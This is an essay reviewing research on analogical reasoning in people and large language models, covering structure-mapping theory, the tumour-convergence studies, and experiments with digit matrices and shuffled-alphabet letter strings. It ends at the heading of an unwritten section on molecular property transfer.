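# Whether language models' success at pattern-completion analogies carries over to open-ended analogies in prose

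## Analogy, pattern-completion tests and open-ended judgement

An analogy compares two cases whose parts are related in the same way, even if the parts themselves are nothing alike. People use analogies to explain (electricity is like water in a pipe), to persuade, and to decide what to do when they have little else to guide them. Psychologists first studied analogies with short puzzles such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", and in the 1980s moved on to stories and problems in prose. Researchers have recently tested large language models on both kinds of material. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

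Language models do well on many pattern-completion puzzles, but in these puzzles most of the analogy is already given. The solver sees both halves of the comparison and fills one gap. A manager who wonders whether her new pricing scheme will turn out like some other company's has to think of the comparison herself, work out how far it holds, and consider whether a different one would hold better. It is not obvious whether a model that is good at the puzzles will also be good at this.

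### An analogy taken apart

In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Donvito and Lieto use the example of a student who is struggling with electric circuits and thinks of a crowd in the subway. A resistor reduces the current in a circuit, just as a tight barrier at the station entrance reduces the number of people who get through. The subway is the *source*, the familiar case on which the analogy draws, and the circuit is the *target*, the new case to which the student applies it. Passengers correspond to electrons, the barrier to the resistor, and the movement of people to the current.

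The two cases have almost no *surface similarity*, which is likeness of topic, objects or wording. They do have *relational similarity*, which is likeness in how their parts are related, especially in what causes what. A subway map looks like a circuit diagram, but we can't infer anything about resistors from that surface similarity. Relational similarity lets us make predictions. A second gate beside the first lets more people in, so a second resistor wired alongside the first should let more current through. It does, though a beginner would probably not expect this from the word "resistor".

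The standard account of how people get from one case to the other is structure-mapping, a theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She describes a person's knowledge of a situation as a network of objects and statements about them. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as LARGE(x). A relation links two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation links whole statements, as CAUSE does when one event brings about another. To draw an analogy is to pair each source object b with a target object t, and then to carry statements across under three rules:

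- Drop the attributes: A(b₁) does not become A(t₁).
- Try to keep the relations: R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- Prefer relations that hang together under a higher-order relation, so that R′[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₃, b₄)] crosses over as a block.

In the subway analogy, CAUSE[OBSTRUCT(barrier, passengers), REDUCE(barrier, flow)] becomes CAUSE[OBSTRUCT(resistor, electrons), REDUCE(resistor, current)], and the passengers' umbrellas are left out. Gentner calls the last rule the systematicity principle. It explains why people carry over some relations and not others, which the other two rules don't. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet and ignore the fact that it is hotter. Both facts are relations, but temperature isn't part of the system that connects mass, distance, attraction and orbit, in which a change to one alters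 the others.

The theory also explains why counting shared features is a poor way to judge an analogy. The analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Later accounts of structure-mapping add two consistency conditions, which Donvito and Lieto state formally. Each element of the source pairs with at most one element of the target, and if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too.

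Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, draw the line differently from Gentner. They count a feature as structural if it causally affects whether the goal is reached, however many objects the statement involves. Their definition is more useful for analogies that guide decisions, since a manager wants to know whether a plan that worked in one situation will work in another. In most examples, the same features count as structural under both definitions.

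### What the solver has to do

Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, give a business case that separates the steps of drawing an analogy. A drone maker is considering charging clients by the flight hour instead of selling them drones. The company would keep ownership of the drones and maintain them. The comparison that readily comes to mind is razors and blades, where a durable product is followed by a stream of payments. Thinking of such a candidate without being pointed to it is called *retrieval*.

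*Mapping* means lining up the parts of the two businesses. The razor comparison starts to fail at this step, because the razor company makes its margin on blades, while the drone maker's nearest equivalent, spare parts and upkeep, is a cost. A less famous candidate is the "power-by-the-hour" scheme for Rolls-Royce jet engines, in which the manufacturer keeps the engine, earns in proportion to use and carries the operating risk. *Inference* is the step from a mapping to a conclusion about the target. If the engine scheme is the right model, the drone maker should expect to bear risks that its customers used to bear. *Matching* means choosing between candidates by comparing how well the relations of each fit, and here the jet engine scheme fits better.

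Gentner's recent entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the process differently, into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. Evaluation means judging whether an analogy is consistent, true to the facts of the target and relevant to the goal. Sen and colleagues treat matching as a separate problem because a person can find a single analogy acceptable by these criteria without learning that a better one was available. The steps also do not follow a strict order. Holyoak and Koh note that picking out a source may already require some preliminary mapping.

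Test formats differ greatly in how much of this they leave to the solver.

| Format | What the solver starts with | Retrieval | Mapping | Inference | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrix | A 3 by 3 grid of numbers with one cell blank | No | Yes, along rows and columns already laid out | Yes | No |
| Letter string | "abc changes to abd; what does pqr change to?" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
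| Molecular pair | A molecule with a known property, and a second molecule | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Word pair | "planet is to sun as electron is to what?" | Of a word only, and only without a list of options | Yes | Yes | Only if the options are whole pairs |
| Story choice | One story and two or more candidates | No | Yes | Little or none | Yes, among the candidates supplied |
| Prose problem with several possible sources | Some stories, then a problem | Partly: the stories are fresh in memory, but their relevance may go unmentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
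| Free generation | A topic or problem and nothing else | Yes | Yes | If the task calls for a solution | Yes, among whatever comes to mind |

The formats in the upper rows are *pattern-completion tests*, in which the source and target are fixed and only one element is missing. Those in the last two rows are *open-ended analogy tasks*. Word pairs and story choice fall in between. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that a word-pair question requires retrieval only when it comes without a list of options. Even then, the solver retrieves a single word, which is far less than recalling a jet-engine leasing scheme.

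Some of the "no" entries are slightly oversimplified, because letter strings can be read in more than one way. If abc changes to abd, then lmn might become lmo (move the last letter on by one) or lmd (replace the last letter with d), and Petersen and colleagues describe the second answer as literal but valid. So the solver does make a choice, but only between two rules for the same source.

Analogies in prose also require people to decide what the parts of each case are before mapping them. The parts of a digit matrix are its numbers, but a page about a drone company has hundreds of candidate parts, most of them irrelevant. Sen and colleagues express the difficulty with graphs, in which the nodes are concepts and the links are causes. Call the true causal structure of the target G<sub>T</sub> and the decision maker's picture of it g<sub>T</sub>. A source is worth using if what the decision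 maker knows about it, g<sub>i</sub>, is closer to G<sub>T</sub> than g<sub>T</sub> is. But the decision maker never sees G<sub>T</sub>, which is why she wanted an analogy. A digit matrix, by contrast, shows everything about the target except one number.

### The general and the tumour

The best-known evidence that retrieval and mapping are different abilities comes from Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), in which students at the University of Michigan tried to solve a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, and weaker rays will harm neither. One good solution is for the doctor to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this, and only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects did, both after prompting.

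Before giving students the tumour problem, Gick and Holyoak had them read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads run out from it "like spokes on a wheel", all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits his army and sends a group down each road, and the groups converge on the fortress. The general corresponds to the doctor, the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. Of 47 students who read this story and were told it might help, 76% found the converging-rays solution, counting partial versions, against 8% of 50 who had no story. A third group read a version in which the general splits his army in the same way to stage an impressive parade, and 49% of them found the solution. The weaker correspondence between the parade and the tumour problem lowered the success rate, even though the general's action was the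 same.

All of those students knew that the story was a hint. In the fourth experiment, the researchers disguised it by having students memorise three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, with the fortress story between two irrelevant ones. The students then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 who weren't told, 3 solved it (20%), and two of those gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 of its 43 statements with the hint and between 33 and 34 without it. The students without a hint remembered the source and, judging by the other group, were able to map it onto the problem, but didn't think to do so.

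These groups are small. The difference was smaller in a fifth experiment, which used only the general's story and had 37 students. Of these, 43% found the solution before any hint, including two who found it before reading the story, and 76% had found it by the end. Three years later, Gick and Holyoak reported more experiments in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983). Sen and colleagues cite one in which 8 of 28 people solved the problem without a hint and 14 of 28 with one. According to Holyoak and Koh, typically about 10% of people in the two papers' experiments solved the problem with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and 75% after the hint. The first two figures suggest that only about one person in five makes the connection without a hint. Holyoak and Koh add that even this may be an overestimate, since anyone who reads a story and then gets a problem in the same session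 may suspect that the two are related.

One of the two things that raise the rate is reading a second story. In the 1983 study, people who read two convergence stories, such as the general's and one about firefighters who surround a blaze, and wrote down how the two were alike solved the tumour problem more often both before and after the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that success rose with the quality of those descriptions. Gick and Holyoak took the 1983 result to mean that people had formed a general schema, something like "when one strong force would do damage, use many weak ones from all sides". A person with the schema no longer needs to recall the general's story. That complicates any test of a language model, because its training text presumably contains the convergence idea many times, and very likely the tumour problem itself, which was already in an introductory psychology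 textbook by 1981.

The other factor is surface similarity. Holyoak and Koh tested students who had studied the tumour problem in class three to seven days earlier. The students had to mend the filament of a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Nobody mentioned the tumour problem, but 81% of the 21 students proposed converging beams, compared with 10% of a control group. A laser resembles an X-ray more than an army does. Petersen and colleagues would call this a *near* analogy, because the two cases come from similar domains, and the fortress a *far* one.

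People tend to recall stories by their surface similarity but judge analogies between them by shared plot. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had 30 students read a set of stories and, about a week later, read new ones and write down any old story that came to mind. In one old story, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers, and he promises in return never to shoot at hawks. Students recalled the original 78% of the time when the new story had similar characters and events but a different plot. They recalled it 44% of the time when the new story had the same plot but different characters, such as a small country that placates a warlike neighbour by selling it computers. However, when they rated how safely one could draw conclusions from one story about the other, they gave pairs with the same plot 4.40 out of 5 and pairs with similar characters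 and events 2.80. The instructions had warned them against superficial resemblance, which may have influenced the ratings, but the researchers removed the warning in a later experiment and report the same difference between recall and judgement across the series.

Critics objected that recalling an experimenter's stories is an artificial task, and that people often draw analogies between distant subjects when arguing a point. Gentner's encyclopedia entry describes a test of this objection using popular films. Participants had to argue a point about a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, but they weren't told about the parallel. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Surface resemblance therefore still mattered outside the memory experiment, although some participants used the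 film without it, and experts do better within their own field.

### The objection to the puzzles

Drawing on this history, Sen and colleagues argue that most studies of analogy in language models use highly stylised tasks, such as non-visual versions of Raven's matrices (an intelligence test in which one completes a grid of patterns) and the transfer of properties between molecules. In each, the researcher fixes a single source and a single target, and the model supplies a missing element or picks from a set list. They grant that such tests are useful for finding out whether a model can pick up a structural pattern. But the tests don't require the judgement that the drone maker has to make, particularly the matching. In their own experiment, which used prose problems with two possible sources, models rarely missed a valid analogy when cued but often accepted a false one.

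They make a similar complaint about the classic human work, where a single source story left nothing to choose between. This is slightly unfair to the fourth experiment of 1980, which had three stories. But Gick and Holyoak had written the other two to be as unlike the tumour problem as possible, so a student who checked each story in turn would have had no trouble finding the right one. The experiment lacked the tempting wrong candidates that make the drone case hard.

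The objection describes the tests correctly, as the table above shows. It concerns their *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. But a test can leave out most of an ability and still predict it well, as a vocabulary quiz may predict how well someone reads. In people, scores on different reasoning tests tend to rise and fall together. The omission does harm only if solvers fail at the missing steps. Gick and Holyoak's students plainly did, since their success rate fell from 92% to 20% without the hint. A language model might fail elsewhere, retrieving easily and matching badly or the reverse, and only tests that include those steps can show which.

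### Three meanings of "carries over"

The claim that skill at analogy puzzles carries over to prose can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

Saying that success carries over may mean only that the same model succeeds at both pattern-completion and prose analogies. This is easy to check by giving one model both kinds of test, and a positive result is useful. But it would not show that the two successes are related, since the model may have learned to solve matrix problems from one part of its training and to compare business cases from another.

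Carrying over may mean that models which score higher on puzzles also score higher on open-ended analogies. This matters to someone using benchmark results to choose a model for advice. Establishing it takes many models. Because the claim is about rank, it could be true even if every model were poor at prose analogies, provided the ones better at puzzles were less poor. It could also fail when every model does well at both, because scores bunched near the maximum leave no differences to predict. A strong correlation might only reflect that bigger models trained on more text tend to be better at most things.

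Carrying over may also mean that the model uses the same internal process for both kinds of analogy, so that the process that matches the rows of a matrix also matches the drone maker with the engine maker. Test scores alone can't establish this, because two quite different processes can give the same answers. Researchers have to look inside the model, and preferably disrupt the suspected process to see whether both abilities get worse.

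A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A model could use the same mapping process for grids and prose but still give bad advice about drones because it habitually settled on the first source that came up. Gick and Holyoak's uncued students were in a similar position. They could presumably have mapped the fortress onto the tumour as well as their classmates did, but most of them never tried.

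## Tests with digit matrices and letter strings

The best-known claim that language models can reason by analogy rests largely on two kinds of puzzle, digit matrices and letter strings. These puzzles require little knowledge beyond the digits and the alphabet, so a wrong answer suggests that the solver failed to find the pattern or to apply it. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how to interpret a right answer. The model may have worked out the pattern, or its training text may have contained so many similar puzzles that it can fill the gap without doing so.

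### Three puzzles worked by hand

The following digit matrix combines two rules from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), the study that started the dispute.

```
[6 1]  [9 8]  [4 5]
[5 8]  [8 5]  [3 1]
[4 5]  [7 1]  [ ? ]
```

Each cell holds two digits, and each digit follows its own rule. The left-hand digits fall by one from row to row, going 6, 5, 4 in the first column and 9, 8, 7 in the second. The third column starts with 4 and 3, so it must end with 2. The right-hand digits are the same three in each row but in a different order, with 1, 8, 5 in the first row and 8, 5, 1 in the second. The last row already has 5 and 1, so it needs an 8, and the missing cell is [2 8]. The puzzle counts as an analogy because the solver works out how the parts of the complete rows and columns are related, then makes the incomplete ones match.

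In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another (the source) and applies the same change to a new string (the target). If a b c d changes to a b c e, the last letter has been replaced by the next letter of the alphabet, so i j k l changes to i j k m. Some versions are harder because the target differs from the source in more than its letters. If the target is i i j j k k l l, the solver has to treat each pair of letters as a unit to get i i j j k k m m.

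Now suppose that the alphabet runs like this:

```
Letters 1 to 10:   x y l k w b f z t n
Letters 11 to 18:  j r q a h v g m
Letters 19 to 26:  u o p d i c s e
```

If x y l k changes to x y l w, what does j r q a change to? In this reordered alphabet, w is the letter after k, so the rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after a is h, so the answer is j r q h. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would say j r q b.

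Researchers call a puzzle like this a *counterfactual variant* because it applies the rule of a familiar puzzle to unfamiliar material. Someone who has grasped the rule "move the last letter forward by one" should be able to apply it to any ordered list. A model that has only learned which strings tend to follow others in ordinary text should do much worse.

### GPT-3 against undergraduates

Webb and colleagues gave digit matrices and letter strings to undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and to GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022). They invented the digit matrices for the study so that neither the students nor the model could have seen one before.

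The rules, however, are those of the picture test, Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices. An earlier research group had catalogued the rules behind Raven's pictures, and Webb and colleagues wrote a program that filled grids with digits according to the same rules:

- *Constant*: a digit repeats along a row or column. If every row reads 5, 1, 9, the missing last digit is 9.
- *Distribution of three*: each row has the same three digits in a different order, as with the right-hand digits above.
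- *Progression*: digits rise or fall by one or two. If the rows are 3 5 7, 1 3 5 and 5 7 ?, the answer is 9.
- *Logic*: one cell in each row combines the other two. In a row that reads [6 4] [6 1] [4 1], the last cell keeps the digits that occur in only one of the first two cells, so a row that begins [4 1] [1 3] ends with [4 3].

Problems of the first three types could combine several rules, each with its own position in the cell.

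Putting a Raven's item into text removes part of the original task. Someone looking at the pictures has to pick out the shapes in each cell and separate their attributes, such as shape and size, before searching for rules. In a digit matrix, each attribute is already a digit in a fixed position. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that the later reasoning is much the same, because their students made about as many errors on the digits as 80 people in an earlier study had made on the pictures. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who disputes that the two tests are equally complex and difficult. Similar human error rates don't settle that question, because people pick out shapes with little effort and would make few errors at that step anyway. GPT-3 could not process images, so its result concerns finding rules among symbols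 that someone else had already separated.

Forty students each solved 32 matrices, and GPT-3 solved 40 versions of nearly every type. The model did better on average. When solvers had to produce the missing cell, the odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times as high for GPT-3 as for the students (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91). If students got 70% right, for example, the model would get about 81% right. When solvers chose from eight options, the odds ratio was 6.27 (3.28 to 11.99). The students' scores varied widely, and the best of them answered every problem correctly.

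The types of matrix that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.39 across the 32 types. Progressions were harder than other rules, and logic problems were harder when matching digits did not line up from cell to cell. Webb and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of a human-like process. But when the digits in logic problems did not line up, the students' odds of a correct answer fell by about half, while GPT-3's fell by 94%.

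In the letter-string test, 57 students solved 28 problems each. The odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times as high for GPT-3 as for the students (1.34 to 2.31), and most of the advantage came from simple problems like the i j k l example. GPT-3 also did well on problems that applied a letter pattern to words, such as "if a b c changes to a b d, what does cold cool warm change to?" (the answer is cold cool hot). It did somewhat worse without the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or when the puzzle was written as a full sentence, but it stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average.

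De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the study with Mixtral-8x7B, a December 2023 model whose parameters anyone can download. Public access matters because OpenAI later withdrew text-davinci-003, so nobody outside the company can run it again. Mixtral reproduced the digit-matrix and story effects but did not outperform people on the letter strings.

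GPT-3's lead on letter strings may also depend on which people it is compared with. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the original problems on text-davinci-003 before it became unavailable, and it scored close to what Webb and colleagues had reported. Lewis and Mitchell's human participants, recruited online, did better than the UCLA students on the simple problems, where GPT-3 had gained most of its lead. The models' advantage on digit matrices has held up better. The online participants got 71.5% of the original matrices right, compared with about 81% for versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023.

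### Shuffled alphabets, symbols and a moved blank

Hodel and West doubted that the letter-string puzzles GPT-3 solved were new to it. Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s, and Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss them. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example, it gave some. They call this evidence only circumstantial because ChatGPT was trained on more data than GPT-3.

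They therefore altered the puzzles by shuffling the alphabet into the order shown above and widening the step from one place to two, so that in ordinary letters a b c d would become a b c f. With both changes, text-davinci-003 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six problem types: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, and repairing a sequence that contains a wrong letter. It did about as well as before on deleting a repeated letter and on sorting. The answers to those two contain only letters already in the target, so the solver doesn't have to find a new one in the alphabet. The 121 undergraduates tested at the University of Washington did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals.

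A low score could also mean that the model failed to follow the instruction to use a fictional alphabet. Hodel and West checked this by shuffling the alphabet while keeping the step at one place. On every problem type but one, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy, which they take to show that it could handle the new format. This standard is lenient, because the model could meet it even if shuffling alone eliminated more than half of its correct answers.

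Lewis and Mitchell varied how unfamiliar the alphabet was by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, with seven different alphabets for each number, and by making alphabets out of symbols that aren't letters. They tested 263 people online, along with GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across all the alphabets, people got 75.4% of the simple problems right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became stranger, while the models' accuracy dropped, most of all on symbols.

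Human accuracy fell, however, when the target also differed in form from the source, for example by doubling its letters or reversing their order. It was 35.8% with one such difference and 26.0% with three. With one difference, people did much worse on symbols than on letters, and with three, both people and models did badly in every alphabet. So people were steadier than models mainly on the easiest puzzles, where human accuracy was high.

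Lewis and Mitchell then altered the digit matrices, which nobody had done before. In one variant, they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell. In another, they replaced the digits with symbols and left out progressions, because symbols have no natural order. Another 301 people solved these or the original problems.

| | Original digit matrices | Blank in a random cell | Symbols instead of digits |
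|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Using symbols instead of digits made almost no difference to anyone's accuracy. This counts against the idea that the models were relying on familiar runs of digits, since unfamiliar symbols should then have lowered their scores. By contrast, moving the blank lowered both models' accuracy by about 33 percentage points, even though the rules were the same and GPT-4 correctly named the position of the blank in all nine trials. GPT-3.5 did so in only six, so it may not always have understood the task. One possible reason for the drop is that language models produce text from left to right. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is the next thing to write, but when it is in the middle, the model has to use cells that come after it.

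### The argument about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu accepted that models fail on shuffled alphabets but attributed the failure to poor counting rather than an inability to draw the analogy. Solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, they argued, requires converting letters into positions in the list, and language models are known to be bad at counting the items in a list. They made this argument in a 2024 preprint, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, and published a revised version under the same title in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

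They tested this with a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 that could write and run small programs. In one example, using the alphabet above, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the target is k w b f. Without being told to use code or pay attention to positions, GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions of the letters. Counted from zero, the source positions went from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17. The model concluded that the last letter had moved forward two places, found that k w b f occupies positions 3 to 6, and looked up position 8, which gave the correct answer, k w b t.

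Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7% of the problems right. With code, it did about as well as the people Webb and colleagues had recruited online (99 people for one-place steps and 97 for two-place steps). When the version with code was told not to use it, as a control, its accuracy was 22.5%, so the improvement came from running the code. Reasoning in words before answering helped GPT-4 somewhat, but it still did worse than people. Separately, when asked how far apart two letters in the shuffled alphabet were, for distances of up to two places, GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time.

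They also checked whether GPT-4 was recalling answers to Hodel and West's puzzles, which were public before its training data ended. On a freshly shuffled alphabet, the version with code did almost exactly as well as before. Without code, an older version whose training data predated the puzzles did about as badly as the newer one. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't recalling the answers.

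GPT-4 with code did about as well as people, but its score was still modest. The errors that Webb and colleagues list in the preprint imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps. It missed nine of the ten two-place problems that involved extending a sequence. In those nine, it didn't use code to measure the step and treated it as one place, which fits the counting explanation well.

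The sequence-repair problems fit it less well. GPT-4 with code missed all 20 of them, but in 16 cases its answer followed another rule that was also consistent with the example. Sorting problems show how this can happen. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into alphabetical order, but "swap the second letter and the fourth" describes the change equally well. For the target h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. A solver who gives the second answer has still drawn an analogy, though not the intended one. Lewis and Mitchell had found that people's errors on such problems often involved alternative rules too.

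Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires understanding "next" and "previous" in that alphabet, which the models appeared to do, rather than knowing that b is the sixth letter. When they asked GPT-4 for the letter after a given one, it was right every time in all the alphabets they tried, and it was right at least 97% of the time about the letter before. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter strings to avoid arithmetic. In their view, converting the letters to numbers makes an unfamiliar puzzle familiar, when the test was meant to measure the ability to work in an unfamiliar one. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve hard problems by restating them in more familiar terms, and that GPT-4 found its restatement without help.

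GPT-4's perfect score on "what comes after k?" is compatible with its 10.8% on "how far apart are these letters?" because the questions require different steps. The prompt contains an alphabet in which w comes right after k, so a model can answer the first question by finding k and copying the next letter. To solve the puzzle, it must also recognise that replacing k with w is a move of one place. Webb and colleagues call this step counting, but it could also be called finding the relation in the source, which is where any analogy begins. On that reading, the two sides disagree less about what GPT-4 could do than about whether this step is part of analogy.

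The counting explanation fits the digit-matrix results less well. Filling a blank in the middle of a row of sixes doesn't require counting positions in a list, yet moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score by a third of the available points. Webb and colleagues' reply covers only the letter strings.

### Children, Greek letters and symbols

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, compared models with people who were still learning to reason by analogy. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine at a school in the Netherlands, 62 adults and four models from 2024. The puzzles were short. One was "if a b changes to a c, what does g h change to?" (g i). There were five in the ordinary alphabet, then five with the same rules in Greek, which the children knew only as a "secret code", and five in this invented alphabet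 of symbols:

```
* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :
```

In symbols, the puzzle above starts with `* @` changing to `* %`. The target is `~ $`, and the answer is `~ {`. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Solver | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
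| Claude 3.5 (2024) | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In the ordinary alphabet, GPT-4o matched the adults and scored well above the children. With symbols in place of letters, all four models scored below the children. The children made many mistakes in every alphabet, but unfamiliar material didn't cause them to make more, as it did for the models.

To find the cause, Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule on its own. All the models could repeat a character in any alphabet, but in the symbol alphabet they had trouble moving back one place or forward two, which requires using the order of the list. Yet when asked directly which character came before or after another, Claude 3.5 answered about equally well in all three alphabets, so its falling scores on the analogies can't be entirely due to not knowing the order. Lewis and Mitchell found something similar with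 GPT-4.

The errors differed as well. Given "a b changes to a c", a solver can copy the change literally, replacing the second letter with c, and answer g c. Adults and children essentially never did this, but literal answers ranged from 5% of all responses for Claude 3.5 to 21% for Gemma 2. Stevenson and colleagues grant that such an answer could also count as correct. Still, the difference suggests that the models sometimes used a rule about the specific letters in the example, while people looked for one about alphabetical order.

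Stevenson and colleagues tested people and models slightly differently. They spelled out the Greek letters for the models ("alpha", "beta") but showed people the characters. They also gave only the models a worked example, which should have helped them. More importantly, they limited each model's reply to ten tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. That was just enough for an answer, with no room to work it out first. Lewis and Mitchell also asked for immediate answers and deliberately left out models that OpenAI and others train to reason at length. They agree with Webb and colleagues that a simple prompt is the best test of whether a model can reason by analogy unaided. But such a prompt is a poor guide to how well a model performs when it can reason at length, which is how people now often use these systems.

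### Five models from 2026

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested newer models from five companies on shuffled-alphabet puzzles. It used the six problem types and two step sizes from the earlier dispute, with 600 problems for each step size. GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning-effort setting, and the other models ran at their default settings.

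| Model (all 2026) | Company | One-place steps | Two-place steps | Weakest problem type with two-place steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extending a sequence (93%) |
| Kimi-K3 | Moonshot AI | 90.5% | 85.3% | Repairing a sequence (48%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sorting (30%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 64.3% | 62.7% | Repairing a sequence (3%) |
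| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 58.7% | 29.5% | Repairing a sequence (7%) |

Long and colleagues put human accuracy with two-place steps in Webb and colleagues' study at 51.5%. Four of the five models scored higher, and GLM-5.3 scored well below that. The human figure is not a firm benchmark, because the participants were online workers paid three dollars for a session of at most ten minutes, and Hodel and West's students had shown no such difficulty with two-place steps in the same alphabet.

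GPT-5.4, the best of the five models, has essentially solved the shuffled-alphabet test. In 2023 and 2024, poor performance on this test was the main evidence that language models could not generalise a simple rule. On problems with one-place steps, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% at its lowest effort setting and 99.2% at its highest. This is in line with Webb and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 did better when it could reason in words first. But taking longer did not guarantee higher accuracy. GLM-5.3 took an average of 63.8 seconds per one-place problem and had the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5.4 took 11.4 seconds at its highest setting.

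A model can still do well on most of these puzzles and fail almost all of one type. Qwen3.8-27B repaired 3% of the two-place sequences but averaged 62.7% overall, so it must have got about 75% right on the other five types. Some of these failures may come from the scoring. Long and colleagues counted only an exact match with the intended answer as correct, and GPT-4 had often followed a different but valid rule when repairing sequences. A score of 3% could therefore mean that a model cannot repair a sequence, or that it consistently infers a different rule from the example. Telling these apart would require looking at the wrong answers.

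The alphabet is also more familiar than it was. Long and colleagues used only one, which they took from the benchmark of Webb and colleagues, who had borrowed their problems from Hodel and West. Those problems have been on the internet since 2023, so models from 2026 may have trained on them. This is unlikely to explain all of the results, since GLM-5.3 presumably had access to much the same public web pages and got fewer than a third of the two-place problems right. A second alphabet, such as the one Webb and colleagues made as a check in 2024, would have removed the doubt.

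### What unfamiliar material can separate

Counterfactual variants help show whether a model has a general rule or relies on familiar material. If a model solves a puzzle in an alphabet that nobody has used before, it can't be completing a remembered string, and the most natural explanation is that it has a rule that applies to any ordered list. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the rule, fail to find its place in the list, mishandle the format, or apply a different rule. The experiments above give some support to each explanation. GPT-5.4's success, even with the doubt about the alphabet, is therefore more informative about models in general than GPT-3's failure was. It shows that difficulty with shuffled alphabets was a weakness of particular models and ways of running them.

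This progress has been limited to less familiar alphabets. The prompt still supplies a single source right next to the target, so even a perfect score on every alphabet would leave retrieval and matching untested. Webb and colleagues recognised part of this limitation in their original study, noting that people can search long-term memory for a useful source, while their tests covered only reasoning about material already in the prompt.

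Webb and colleagues nevertheless took GPT-3's success with digit matrices as evidence of the core abilities behind analogy in general, because people who do well on one kind of analogy test tend to do well on others, whether the tests use words, pictures or numbers. In their reply on counting, they argued that analogy and counting are separate processes, and that there is no particular reason to expect skill at one to accompany skill at the other in an artificial system, as it does in people. That is a reasonable defence of GPT-4, but it also weakens the earlier inference. If a model can reason by analogy but can't count to two, it might also be able to complete any matrix but not tell a good business comparison from a bad one.

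## Tests that transfer a property from one molecule to another

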